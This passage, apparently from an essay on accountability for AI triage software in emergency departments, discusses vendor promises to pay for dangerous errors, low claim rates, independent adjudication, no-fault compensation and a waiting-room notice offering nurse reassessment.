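A vendor's offer to pay for its errors is convincing because a careless vendor could not afford it. Suppose a triage vendor promises $100,000 for every dangerous error at a hospital with 80,000 visits a year. If it makes one such error in every 100,000 visits, it can expect to pay $80,000 a year. If it makes one in every 1,000, it can expect to pay $8 million. Copying a good vendor's documents would cost a careless vendor much less than keeping this promise.

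But the promise is worth little if hardly anyone claims. Only about one policyholder in 500 reportedly appeals against UnitedHealthcare's denials. If victims claimed at that rate, the bad vendor would expect to pay just $16,000. Patients would need to know that software influenced their care and be able to complain without a lawyer. Someone other than the vendor or the hospital would also have to decide the claim, for the same reason that auditors need independence. An outside decision matters most to people who distrust the hospital, though some of them may distrust the courts too.

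Complaints and lawsuits can also help people who never file one. Knowles and Richards expect court cases to help establish what counts as unacceptable AI, and a successful claim may reveal an error that no monitoring had found. But O'Neill warns that professionals who fear complaints spend their time compiling records to protect themselves. Compensation that doesn't require proof of fault would reduce this pressure. The United States has paid for vaccine injuries this way since 1988, using a small tax on each dose.

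Money can't undo a death, so the quickest form of redress matters most in an emergency department. The hospital could post a notice in the waiting room saying that software helps set the order in which patients are seen, and that anyone who feels worse or thinks the order is wrong can ask a nurse to reassess them without looking at the software's recommendation.
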